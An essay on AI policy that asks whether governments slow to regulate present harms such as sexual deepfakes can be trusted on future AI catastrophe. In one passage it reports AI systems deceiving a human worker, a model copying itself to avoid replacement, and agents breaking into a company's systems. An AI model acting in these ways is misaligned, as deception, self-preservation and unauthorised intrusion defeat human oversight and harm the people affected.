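# Can a Government That Is Slow on Present AI Harms Be Trusted to Act Early on Future Ones?

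## What the question asks

AI systems already cause harms such as fake sexual images of real people, and more capable systems might cause disasters later. Many governments that regulate AI have been slow to deal with the present harms, and some of them now promise to act early against the disasters. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether the slowness is a good reason to doubt the promises.

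Sexual deepfakes show how slowly a government can respond. A deepfake is an AI-generated video or image that attaches one person's face to someone else's body. In VICE's *Deepfakes were created as a way to own women's bodies*, the journalist Samantha Cole recounts that a Reddit user began posting them toward the end of 2017, and that she helped publish the first in-depth article about them that December. Within weeks, other users had built an app that made the method easy. By 2019, the Amsterdam security firm Deeptrace had found that 96% of deepfake videos were pornographic, with more than 134 million views, according to DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise*. The US Congress made publishing such images a federal crime in spring 2025, more than seven years after the first article. Almost forty states had already passed some form of law against online abuse, according to *TAKE IT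 DOWN Act Becomes Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. He was worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, in ways nobody could fully understand or be sure of controlling. No such loss of control has happened. In the announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain promises to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its G20 presidency in 2027, with guardrails that include prompt reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers. Britain's ban on making sexual deepfakes of adults had taken effect only in February 2026, under regulations from the Ministry of Justice (2026).

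### Harms, risks and when a government acts

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee faced the same problem in May 2025, when it held a hearing on automated decision systems and frontier models. Automated decision systems are fairly simple tools that learn from past data to score or rank people for narrow purposes such as hiring, bail or medical care. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In its background paper, *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), the committee called the risks of automated decisions concrete and common. It called the risks of frontier models "speculative and remote" for the moment, though possibly catastrophic, and asked how the legislature should weigh the two.

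*Documented present harms* are injuries from AI systems in use that are already recorded in cases, court filings or studies, and there are many of them. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, an algorithm that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. A 2019 study found that a health-care algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally at-risk white patients. The health system had historically spent less on Black patients with the same conditions, and the algorithm reproduced that pattern.

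A *speculative risk* is a possible future harm with no past cases from which to estimate its probability. Burnham's self-improving AI is an example. The term doesn't imply that the harm is likely or unlikely, because having no base rate is different from having a low one.

Documented harms can come from frontier models as well as from automated decisions. When the committee drew up its list, frontier models had already led to deepfakes, biased outputs, privacy violations and job losses. The committee considered widespread harm by malicious users, and humans losing control of the AI itself, to be less established. The same model can therefore cause a documented harm this year and pose a speculative risk for the next.

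For the speculative part, the committee borrowed the term "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts early on thin evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for better evidence and capabilities then jump, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk. This dilemma doesn't explain delay on documented harms, because legislators can still argue about remedies and costs but already know the harm exists.

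California had not finished addressing either present or future AI harms when the committee met. Its most comprehensive proposal on automated decisions, AB 1018, was still a bill nine years after the COMPAS study. The legislature passed SB 1047, the main proposal on frontier models, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

The last two terms concern timing. *Reactive policy* means rules or enforcement that a government adopts after a harm has occurred and been recorded. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) describes a clear example, an American law that criminalises publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them on request. *Pre-emptive action* means rules, powers or spending that a government adopts to prevent a harm that has not yet occurred. Britain's latest Budget put £500 million into AI-powered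 cyber defences, frontier AI testing, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The testing money is pre-emptive, but the cyber defence money is harder to classify because Burnham defended that work by citing a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he suspected AI tools had made possible.

A reactive rule is one that a government adopts after harm has occurred, but it can still require checks before new harm occurs. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment, a check against safety and quality requirements, before they sell it. The check comes before the product can injure anyone, but the rule is still reactive to harms such as discrimination, which had years of cases behind it. A government might be good at such advance checks and still have no practice at acting on a danger that has not yet produced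 any cases.

### Four things "credible" can mean

A promise to act is credible when the public and the firms it would bind rightly expect the government to keep it. That expectation can fail in four ways, and people who call a government's AI plans "not credible" often don't say which one they mean.

1. *Follow-through*: the government will in fact act when the time comes.
2. *Sincerity*: it means what it says now.
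3. *Competence*: it can act well enough for the action to work.
4. *Expected enforcement*: firms believe that breaking the rules will cost them, and behave accordingly.

Britain's deepfake ban shows how a government can pass one of these tests and fail another. In January 2025 ministers announced that they would make it a crime to create a sexually explicit deepfake of someone without consent, and Parliament enacted the offence that summer. This is decent evidence of sincerity. But ministers did not bring the section into force, so for months nobody could be prosecuted under it, and critics accused the government of moving too slowly, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026). A public scandal over sexualised images that people made with Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, prompted ministers to act. The justice minister, Davies-Jones, told Parliament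 in a letter, *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images* (2026), that she had signed the necessary regulations on 15 January 2026, and the offence took effect on 6 February. Campaigners welcomed it in the End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Survivors and campaigners welcome new deepfake law* (2026), but said that many women and girls had been harmed during the delay.

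Officials can also be sincerely concerned about a future danger and still reject a bill meant to address it. SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down promptly, and avoid releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it lacked an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. Newsom may have been sincere, as the working group on frontier models he then commissioned suggests,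 but anyone judging by his sincerity alone would have wrongly expected him to sign the bill.

Competence is another separate matter, and the California committee recorded a small failure of it. In 2022, Toronto used a predictive tool to decide when bacteria made its public beaches unsafe for swimming. City officials acted to prevent illness before it happened, but the beaches stayed open on 64% of the days when the water was unsafe, because the tool's predictions were wrong and officials never overrode them.

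Expected enforcement depends on what firms believe about the government, so even a sincere and capable government can fail on this count. In the summer of 2023, executives of AI companies met President Biden and made voluntary commitments on AI risks. Whatever the White House intended, the commitments themselves carried no legal penalty for a company that broke them.

Slowness on deepfakes is stronger evidence about some of these four than about others. It counts most directly against follow-through. After seven years of delay, a platform might also reasonably discount the next announcement. The slowness is weaker evidence about sincerity, and it is little evidence about competence until the laws have been in force long enough to show results.

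### How the dispute arose

The dispute over present and future AI harms became public in the spring of 2023. On 28 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Three days later, four researchers responded. The letter had cited their well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" draws attention from harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. They said it also makes a product sound like an agent, which shifts blame away from the people who build it. They called for regulation that forces companies to document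 their training data and holds them accountable for what their systems produce. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

On 30 May, hundreds of scientists and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a starker warning, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender replied in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They argued that policy should follow solid research on harms that people already suffer, such as wrongful arrests, deepfake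 pornography and discrimination in housing and health care. They called the 2023 voluntary commitments "toothless" and accused corporate labs of steering regulators toward imaginary scenarios. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has made a similar complaint about the timing of regulation, saying that most of the attention goes to what AI might do one day, while misinformation and inequality are problems now.

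The two camps agreed on more than their tone suggests. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which accompanied the one-sentence warning, called it crucial to address the harms that people were already feeling. Signatories of the pause letter asked for liability for harm that AI causes and for watermarks on synthetic media, and Gebru and her co-authors endorsed the watermarks. The camps disagreed about where to direct limited political attention and whether the larger danger was real. The argument continued in Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), a September podcast that discussed whether existential fears are overshadowing immediate threats.

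Whether to trust a government's promises is a separate question from what it should prioritize, though the two are often raised together. Hanna and Bender made a claim about what policy *should* address, while someone who doubts Burnham's pledge because of the deepfake delay is predicting what a government *will* do. A person who thinks loss of control is the gravest danger of the century can make that prediction, and may be more alarmed by it than anyone. Someone who wants present harms dealt with first might still expect governments to handle a sudden emergency rather well.

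### Why "speculative" is contested

Hanna and Bender wrote of "the fantasy of all-powerful machines possibly going rogue". The California committee was more careful, but in May 2025 its evidence about loss of control still came from research settings. In one test, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker to solve a puzzle meant to block bots, and claimed to be a person with impaired vision. In another, a model due for replacement copied itself onto the computer meant for its successor.

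Fourteen months later, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Security experts had warned for years that AI would one day manage such an attack (Axios, *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026). The mood changed even among critics of the industry. In the left-wing magazine The Nation, Futrelle called for fear and aggressive regulation (*Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, 2026).

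How far the label should change depends on the risk. AI agents have already acted against real systems without permission, so that risk is no longer speculative, but there is no record of a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours ranks loss of control as the world's most pressing problem. Its *'Warning shots' for AI* presents the incidents as theory coming true but concedes that none has done significant damage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree and puts three of the incidents at Level 2 of its scale.

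The hard disagreement is about whether small incidents are early instances of the large one. Many AI safety researchers think they are, and expect such incidents to become more frequent and damaging as agents improve. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue against this extrapolation. The two computer scientists, who have long argued that AI will change society gradually, admit that they underestimated how fast AI would improve at cyberattacks and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. But they argue that cyberattacks have unusual properties that let agents carry them out on their own, and that each other danger, such as biological weapons, needs its own evidence and defences. They also point out that the agents were still far from causing serious harm when the public learned of them.

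On either view, the incidents change what counts as acting early. A government that wrote rules in 2024 against agents breaking into other people's computers would have been acting pre-emptively, but one that writes the same rules in December 2026 is reacting. An observer can measure its delay from July, just as one can measure the delay of the deepfake laws from December 2017.

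## The argument that slowness on known harms predicts failure on future ones

People who make the *track-record argument* infer that a government slow to act on known harms will probably fail on future ones. The journalist Alan Rusbridger made this argument in October 2026 in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*. He wrote that some of AI's own creators think it has a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade, and asked how a democracy can oversee something so lethal when its leaders are "still struggling to get to grips with TikTok".

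The argument is that addressing a documented harm should be easier than preventing a future one, because legislators can hear from victims and study a known cause. To prevent a future harm, a government must act without victims to point to and impose burdens now for a benefit that nobody will see if the policy works. A government that can't manage the easier task therefore seems unlikely to manage the harder one.

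Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The government has been slow to act on AI harms that are already on record.
2. Some lasting trait of that government caused most of the delay.
3. The government will still have the trait when a future risk calls for action.
4. The trait will hinder early action at least as much as it hindered the response to known harms.
5. Nothing else about the future risk, such as public fear or military interest, will make up for the trait.

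Conclusion: the government will probably not act early enough, so nobody should rely on its promise to do so.

The deepfake laws support premise 1 well in the United States and Britain. People who make the argument disagree mainly about premise 2, and the trait they choose affects how convincing the rest of the argument is and what they want done.

### Politicians and agencies that can't do the job

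Rusbridger thinks the trait is ignorance, and most of his evidence comes from hearings in the US Congress. In 2018 Senator Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg how he could sustain a business whose product was free, and Zuckerberg had to explain that Facebook ran ads. The same year a congressman challenged the head of Google about something that had appeared on an iPhone, which Apple makes. Rusbridger sees the same weakness in 2008, when few British MPs understood the financial derivatives that had crashed the economy, and in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks exposed surveillance programmes that most lawmakers couldn't understand. In both cases nearly all the experts worked for the organisations that needed watching. This is his best point, because it's also true of AI companies. He also asked ChatGPT how many of the 650 MPs could properly question those companies, and it named one, who has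 a doctorate in computational biology. This evidence is less persuasive, because MPs can also hire experts.

Ignorance of the technology is a poor explanation for Congress's delay on deepfakes. A legislator doesn't need to understand neural networks to see why a fake sexual image harms the person in it, and Congress still took more than seven years to act. The delay is therefore not good evidence that ignorance will hamper a government that faces self-improving AI, though it may well do so.

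In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, the technology writer Karl Bode (2026) says that America's public-interest regulators "no longer function" and that the press is missing this because of its obsession with doomsday. Bode calls the extinction warnings unsubstantiated, so he isn't predicting that governments will fail to stop a rogue AI. But he thinks people could use AI agents to develop bioweapons or dismantle an energy grid. If regulators are as broken as he says, they will be no better at preventing those attacks than at policing the companies that use AI to deny people health care.

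David Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, makes a narrower claim about one administration. He would have pressed for strong regulation under a President Kamala Harris, because he thinks she would have appointed competent people and built up the government's capacity to regulate. He expects nothing sensible from Donald Trump's administration, and thinks the damage done by DOGE, its cost-cutting office, will take a long time to repair. If he is right, premise 3 depends partly on the next election. But his view explains little of the deepfake delay, since four of those seven years fell under Joe Biden.

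### The precedents of carbon, tobacco and social media

The Financial Times column *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake*, from spring 2026, argues mainly from precedent. It says that people take a long time to notice a new technology's downsides and longer still to attempt cautious regulation, which companies then fight. The American scientist Eunice Newton Foote showed in 1856 that carbon dioxide could warm the planet, and global warming remains unsolved. British scientists showed in the 1950s that cigarettes cause cancer, and smoking has legally killed hundreds of millions of people since. Two decades after social media spread, governments are only starting to regulate it, at least for children. The column concludes that a few AI labs will make the decisions that matter and that governments will barely affect them.

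The tobacco and social media cases are failures to react to injuries people were already suffering. Inaction on carbon began as a failure of precaution, because in 1856 Foote had shown only that warming could happen, and nobody could yet point to a victim. That makes carbon the most relevant of the three to a promise like Burnham's, but the case is direct evidence about precaution, so using it requires no inference from slowness on known harms.

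The columnist also based the argument on public indifference, noting that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had drawn a third as many Google searches in a month as the footballer Mo Salah. This part of the argument has since weakened. In late September, Ben Rhodes (2026) wrote in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* that the American public clearly wanted regulation, citing the backlash against data centres.

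### Short-sighted incentives

Maxwell Tabarrok gives the most detailed theory of the trait in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. He argues that a government is thousands of people pursuing their own welfare under loose constraints. In his account, officials have little reason to consider the harm from human extinction, because most of it would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election. He cites public debt and climate change as cases where governments have already behaved this way.

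Officials respond to small, well-organised groups. At a Senate hearing on AI in 2023, senators asked about royalties for local news media and for the country singer Garth Brooks. When Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's warning that superhuman machine intelligence might threaten humanity's existence, he suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind.

Tabarrok expects government control to make the worst dangers worse. Governments raced one another to build nuclear weapons while cracking down on civilian uses of nuclear technology, and he thinks they will treat AI the same way. Laws can also end up working against the aims of the people who campaigned for them. The environmental movement of the 1970s secured the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes US agencies review the environmental effects of projects. According to Tabarrok, the law now has exemptions for oil and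 gas but none for solar or wind farms, so it obstructs the move away from fossil fuels.

This theory explains the deepfake delay better than ignorance does, because the victims were scattered individuals and the platforms were organised companies. But one of its predictions was wrong. Tabarrok wrote in April 2024 that no government would even consider regulating AI that acts against human interests, and a few months later California's legislature passed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement. The governor vetoed the bill, which fits the theory better than the legislature's vote does.

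Several commenters under the post challenged him. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said supporters of regulation already know it often misfires but think a world without it is in even more danger. He compared regulating to operating on a patient who seems likely to die otherwise. Kokotajlo wanted targeted rules, starting with requiring companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do. He also thought a plain pause on development would be harder for companies to bend to their own interests than a more nuanced rule.

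Richard Ngo distrusted the claim that a desperate situation justifies a bad tool. He argued that people who put the risk of catastrophe near 10% should worry that very strong regulation could itself cause a catastrophe, either by leading to totalitarianism or by handing AI to governments that are worse than companies at making it safe.

The commenter cousin_it asked why anyone who distrusts governments for thinking only to the next election would trust firms that think only of the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that owners do care about the long run, because the price of an asset reflects its future. A retiring farmer won't exhaust the soil, since that would lower the price of the farm. This argument works for the farm but poorly for a catastrophe, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, however many other people are harmed. Cousin_it replied that Tabarrok's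 reasoning would also imply that democracy is pointless, because elected politicians who followed only self-interest would always obey the highest bidder.

Seth Herd's comment bears most directly on the argument from government's track record. He wrote that very few people in government even understand the case for existential risk, so nobody has yet seen how officials respond once they do. Because they have children and grandchildren, he argued, understanding the risk might change their attitude entirely. If Herd is right, past inaction on AI catastrophe is weak evidence of how informed officials would act. His point doesn't excuse inaction on deepfakes, which officials understood well enough.

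### Rules that spare today's products

Sarah Myers West is suspicious of the motives behind talk of future AI. In an interview posted by the AI Now Institute, she said that OpenAI worded its calls for regulation carefully, asking for rules on artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) or on models above some threshold. "There's always a qualifier", she said, and the qualifier excluded everything the company was already selling. She thought that tech companies knew regulation was probably coming and backed the kinds that would head off bolder reform. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) writes that cigarette executives answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, whereas AI companies flood public debate with potential future risks.

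Both writers are describing companies. To predict how governments will act, one has to assume that ministers go along with the companies, because a plan against a distant catastrophe requires little of them and offends no one who sells a product today. SB 1047 fits that assumption poorly. Its thresholds made it exactly the kind of plan West describes, so if Governor Newsom had wanted an easy gesture about the future, he could have signed it instead of vetoing it.

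The companies' warnings could also divert attention even if they are sincere. Karpf, a critic of the industry, thinks the AI researchers who warn of extinction believe what they say, but he adds that their warnings feed another cycle of marketing hype.

### Acting early, but badly

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, fears the opposite failure, that governments will act too soon and do damage. He made his case in a 2024 essay, which chandsooran's *Cochrane's Law* quotes at length. Cochrane argues that nobody has ever foreseen the social effects of a major technology, from movable type to social media. In his view, officials who write rules in advance are therefore guessing, and established companies will turn the guesses into protection against competitors. He asks whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rule book for a modern Boeing 737 "without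 killing air travel in the process".

Cochrane's precedents are of governments acting too hastily, nearly the reverse of the Financial Times columnist's. He says Europe all but banned genetically modified food because of vague fears, with no scientific evidence of harm. He also says regulators stifled nuclear power in the 1970s over small radiation exposures, and that this greatly worsened climate change. Each writer has picked cases that suit his argument, so neither list shows how often governments act too late or too hastily.

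On the Cato Institute's 2026 podcast *AI Must We Act Now*, Cochrane applied the argument to proposals that companies should have to convince a regulator a model is safe before releasing it. He said that a chatbot is a means of communication, and that governments that regulate communication in advance end up censoring it. He expected an examiner to begin by asking the model about the 2020 election or Tiananmen Square. He also thought AI companies had a selfish reason to welcome such rules, because they have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on models that soon go out of date and don't want newcomers building on their ideas.

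Cochrane's alternative is to deal with problems as they appear, through competition, the courts and a free press. In the conclusion of his 2024 essay, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* reprints, he writes that if consequences are unforeseeable then the regulatory state is "incapable of doing anything about it". His assurance that "there has always been time to learn" from a technology's side effects is the weak point. That was true of aircraft, because a crash killed the people on board and investigators could study the wreck, but it would not be true of a sudden, irreversible harm. His approach also needs institutions that repair damage promptly once they see it, and the record on deepfakes casts doubt on whether they do.

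Michael Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, would rely on existing laws, with modifications. He argues that AI is many tools used in many sectors, so a single new regime for all of it would be a mistake. He is encouraged that Trump and Lina Khan, who ran the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, both pointed to existing law in September 2026. But Khan's claim was weaker than Lind's, because she wrote that officials should pursue new efforts "alongside enforcing existing laws". Until 2025, federal prosecutors had no specific crime to charge when someone published a deepfake, which shows why she might want both.

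A government that is bad at ordinary policymaking can be slow on ordinary harms and hasty on extraordinary ones. Kapoor and Narayanan explain how in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They would defend society mainly through resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, hospitals and power grids need help finding their security flaws, and companies that sell synthetic DNA need better ways to screen orders. All of this takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, but, they write, "we are not great at normal policymaking". Decades of added veto points and procedure have left the US federal government bad at it. Restricting what AI companies may release is easier, and therefore tempting, because a president can do it alone with emergency powers.

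If they are right, the track-record argument leads to the wrong forecast even when slowness does reflect a lasting trait. A legislature that can't pass ordinary laws may leave the decision to a president who acts early and crudely. People who doubt a promise of early action should then worry about what the government will do, as well as whether it will act early.

### What each version recommends

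The prediction that governments will fail is a reason not to regulate AI only if their attempts would also do harm, because a rule that merely failed would leave the danger unchanged. Tabarrok and Cochrane believe that regulation would do harm, which is why they write so much about capture, censorship and arms races.

West draws nearly the opposite conclusion from her distrust. "Zero Trust AI Governance", the AI Now framework she promoted in the interview, asks lawmakers to act themselves instead of relying on companies' goodwill. She wants them to regulate the products companies already sell, and not to accept rules on future systems as a substitute. Kapoor and Narayanan also want better ordinary policymaking first, but their reason is that it would itself protect people against later misuse of AI. Without it, they think, governments may be forced into harsher and less effective measures.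 Karpf doesn't expect the present US government to regulate current products or improve ordinary policymaking. He wants opponents to slow the industry by fighting its data centres, which would leave time to rebuild the state.

Rusbridger and the Financial Times columnist offer little beyond despair. The columnist compares humanity to passengers in a self-driving car travelling at 300 miles an hour, without seatbelts or headlights, and ends by saying we'll see what happens.

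People can expect AI regulation to fail and still support trying it. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a June 2026 column in The Irish Times, predicts that regulation will very likely fail but says governments should certainly try it anyway. These views are consistent if the danger is large enough to make even a small chance of success worth the effort. *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI*, a column in the same newspaper that September, calls slowing innovation hard but right.

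Rhodes goes further and calls powerlessness an illusion that suits the people who would rather not act. He lists rules that people have discussed for years, including standard safety tests before release, reports of worrying incidents, and clear bans on some uses. If the government refuses, he wants the companies to agree on a pause or a significant slowdown. Karpf has no faith in that remedy because he expects each company to abandon its promises as soon as they become inconvenient.

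### The assumption of a shared cause

A government's slowness on present AI harms predicts failure on future ones only if the same trait of the government causes both. If deepfake laws came late for reasons specific to deepfakes, such as disputes about free speech, then the delay is weak evidence of how the same government would treat a dangerous frontier model.

Jennifer Pahlka (2024), a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, argues that such a trait exists. She calls it diminished state capacity, meaning a reduced ability to achieve policy goals, and blames it for both the botched response to Covid and the failure to build green infrastructure. Covid demanded a fast reaction to a disease that was already spreading, whereas green infrastructure mostly serves to prevent future damage. If one weakness caused both failures, it could plausibly cause failure on deepfakes and on frontier models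 too. But these are only two failures, and the theory also has to account for successes. In the same pandemic, the US government ordered vaccines before they existed, which even Cochrane counts as a success.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the inference depends on the shared trait. Suppose an observer initially gives a government a 50% chance of acting early on a future AI risk, and that 90% of governments that would fail to do so are slow on deepfakes. If the trait is shared, governments that would succeed mostly lack it, and perhaps only 20% of them are slow on deepfakes. Learning that this government was slow should then lower the observer's estimate to about 18%. But if deepfakes are hard for almost any government to regulate, perhaps 60% of the governments that would succeed are also slow on them, and the same delay should lower the estimate only to 40%.

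For the argument to hold, whatever caused the delay on present harms must also affect the people who will have to act on future ones. In Britain, ministers, not Parliament, caused the last months of the delay on deepfakes. In the United States, only Congress could create the missing federal crime, while the emergency powers that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about belong to the president. Congress's slowness is good evidence about how quickly it will pass the next bill, but much weaker evidence about how quickly a president would sign an order that doesn't need Congress.

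## The argument that precaution is a different problem from reaction

People who make the *separate-problem argument* reply that preventing a disaster and responding to a known harm are different jobs, so a government's record at one is a poor guide to the other. A city's fire engines may arrive late while its building inspectors do excellent work, because different people do the two jobs with different tools. On this view, Congress's seven-year delay on deepfakes is weak evidence about whether it will act early on frontier models.

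The reply is directed at premise 4 of the track-record argument, that whatever slowed the response to known harms will hinder early action at least as much. It draws largely on work by legal scholars who study catastrophes. They were mostly trying to explain why governments neglect such dangers, so their work offers limited reassurance about governments.

### How the two jobs differ

Legislators who respond to a documented harm can use data on what has already happened. Deeptrace counted deepfake videos, and ProPublica could check COMPAS's predictions against what defendants went on to do. Officials have no such data for a speculative risk, so they have to rely on theory, laboratory tests and expert judgement. The Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein (2024) describes the extreme case in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible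 outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Sunstein sees no basis for saying whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

A clean record isn't conclusive either. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. Those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

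Mistakes are also easier to correct after an ordinary harm. A late deepfake law can't help the people already injured, but it can protect others, and legislators can amend it if it works badly. After an irreversible disaster, there may be nobody left to protect. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, therefore proposes that regulators who know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should buy an "option" to prevent it, paying something now to keep the ability to act once they know more. SB 1047's shutdown requirement would have worked this way, since it would have cost developers something at once and helped only if a model turned out to be dangerous. Too much caution is also hard to correct, because if a government restricts a technology and no disaster follows, nobody can easily tell whether the restriction prevented one.

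Women whose faces appeared in deepfakes could campaign for a law, but the future victims of an AI catastrophe don't know who they are. Scientists and advocacy groups have to speak for them, using forecasts that a minister can dismiss more easily than a survivor's testimony.

Precaution also burdens different people than reaction does. A criminal penalty for publishing a deepfake falls on someone who has done wrong, whereas a rule against a future danger burdens developers who may never harm anyone, along with their customers. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) warns that politicians may delay a precaution without good reason when its burdens are immediate and its benefits lie in the distant future. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) argues that companies won't take enough precautions on their own, because they compete to build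 the most capable system and don't bear the losses when harm spreads across a whole society.

Finally, preventing harm requires different tools from responding to it. After an injury, courts can order compensation and prosecutors can seek punishment, and the threat of both deters others. That threat is weak against a catastrophe, so officials need the power to require licences and tests before release, and to stop projects. They also need technical staff and access to unreleased models to use these powers well. A government could have excellent prosecutors but lack all of this. The contrast isn't complete, though, because the EU's conformity assessments apply advance checks to harms already on record.

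### The tragedy of the uncommons

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, argued that societies learn from ordinary harms but not from rare catastrophes, a problem he called the "tragedy of the uncommons". The name plays on the "tragedy of the commons", in which people who share a resource such as a fishery each gain by taking more, and together exhaust it. In a 2005 review of Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe* in *Book Reviews*, Wiener argued that societies often avoid exhausting shared resources because the trouble builds gradually. Prices rise as the resource becomes scarce, neighbours watch one another, and governments step in. An asteroid strike or an attack with an engineered germ may come with no such signal and leave little chance to respond.

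Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, attributes the neglect of these dangers to three forces. The *unavailability heuristic* is the tendency to overlook a danger when no example comes to mind. *Mass numbing* means that people's concern doesn't keep pace with the number of possible victims. *Underdeterrence* means that the usual threat of punishment is too weak. Wiener (2010), in *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, a presentation to the OECD, says it is weak because institutions may expect a government to bail them out, or because the disaster may destroy them along with everyone else. He also mentions short-termism, since preventing a rare disaster brings a politician or a banker little benefit in the near term.

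Ordinary people usually worry more than experts about unusual but memorable dangers, and their alarm often pushes governments to act. But Wiener thinks experts worry more about the rarest catastrophes, because no event has alarmed the public. For example, *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* reports that nearly 800,000 people live in Mount Vesuvius's danger zone despite offers of cash to move and dire warnings from volcanologists, and that most of them have never seen it erupt. After a disaster, people tend to overestimate the danger of similar events, so a society can prepare too little beforehand and overreact afterwards, according to the research review *High impact low probability events*.

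A government that waits for public pressure will therefore act late on this kind of danger, even if such pressure works well elsewhere. In Britain, the scandal over Grok finally moved ministers to bring the deepfake offence into force, but no comparable scandal can prompt a government to act before the first catastrophe of this kind.

AI fits the theory only in part. Wiener's 2010 list of possible tragedies included asteroids, financial collapse and microbes from outer space, but not AI. According to *The Big One*, Parson's 2007 review of Posner's book, Posner set superintelligent machines aside in 2004 because they seemed to need decades of further science. Since then AI has produced memorable events, above all the break-in at Hugging Face, and the American public has come to want regulation. Wiener also acknowledged research showing that people sometimes exaggerate rare and dreaded risks.

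The separate-problem argument is weaker if smaller incidents precede an AI catastrophe. Governments could learn from those incidents, but that would mean reacting to recorded events, which they did slowly with deepfakes. Their track record would therefore be relevant. If nothing precedes the catastrophe, the track record matters less, but all the mechanisms that normally prompt governments to act would also be less useful.

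### Different, and also harder

A defender of Burnham's pledge can cite Wiener's mechanisms to explain why the deepfake delay proves little. But each mechanism is also a new reason to doubt the pledge, because it is a reason to expect governments to fail at precaution.

In the previous section's invented example, an observer began with a 50% chance that a government would act early, and 90% of the governments that would fail to do so were slow on deepfakes. If 90% of the governments that would succeed were also slow, learning of the delay leaves the estimate at 50%. The separate-problem argument can stop the estimate from falling but can't raise it, and a reader persuaded by Wiener would probably have started below 50%.

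A better case for optimism is that precaution against AI disasters is easier in some ways than reacting to present harms. Only a few companies train frontier models, whereas a deepfake law has to reach anonymous users on many platforms. Officials can also act on expert advice before voters take an interest. In his OECD presentation, Wiener recommended that central oversight bodies, which review proposed regulations and can send back bad ones, also prompt agencies to deal with uncommons risks. If they did, a small expert office might act when a legislature wouldn't.

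Such an office would have to keep its influence through years in which nothing went wrong. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) notes that people with interests at stake have a reason to disparage those who warn of danger. He wants institutions designed to resist this, and compares them to a hospital in which managers can't overrule consultants on critical care. Few governments protect their technical advisers in that way, and ministers would object, with some justification, that nobody elected the advisers.

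### Asking for proof first

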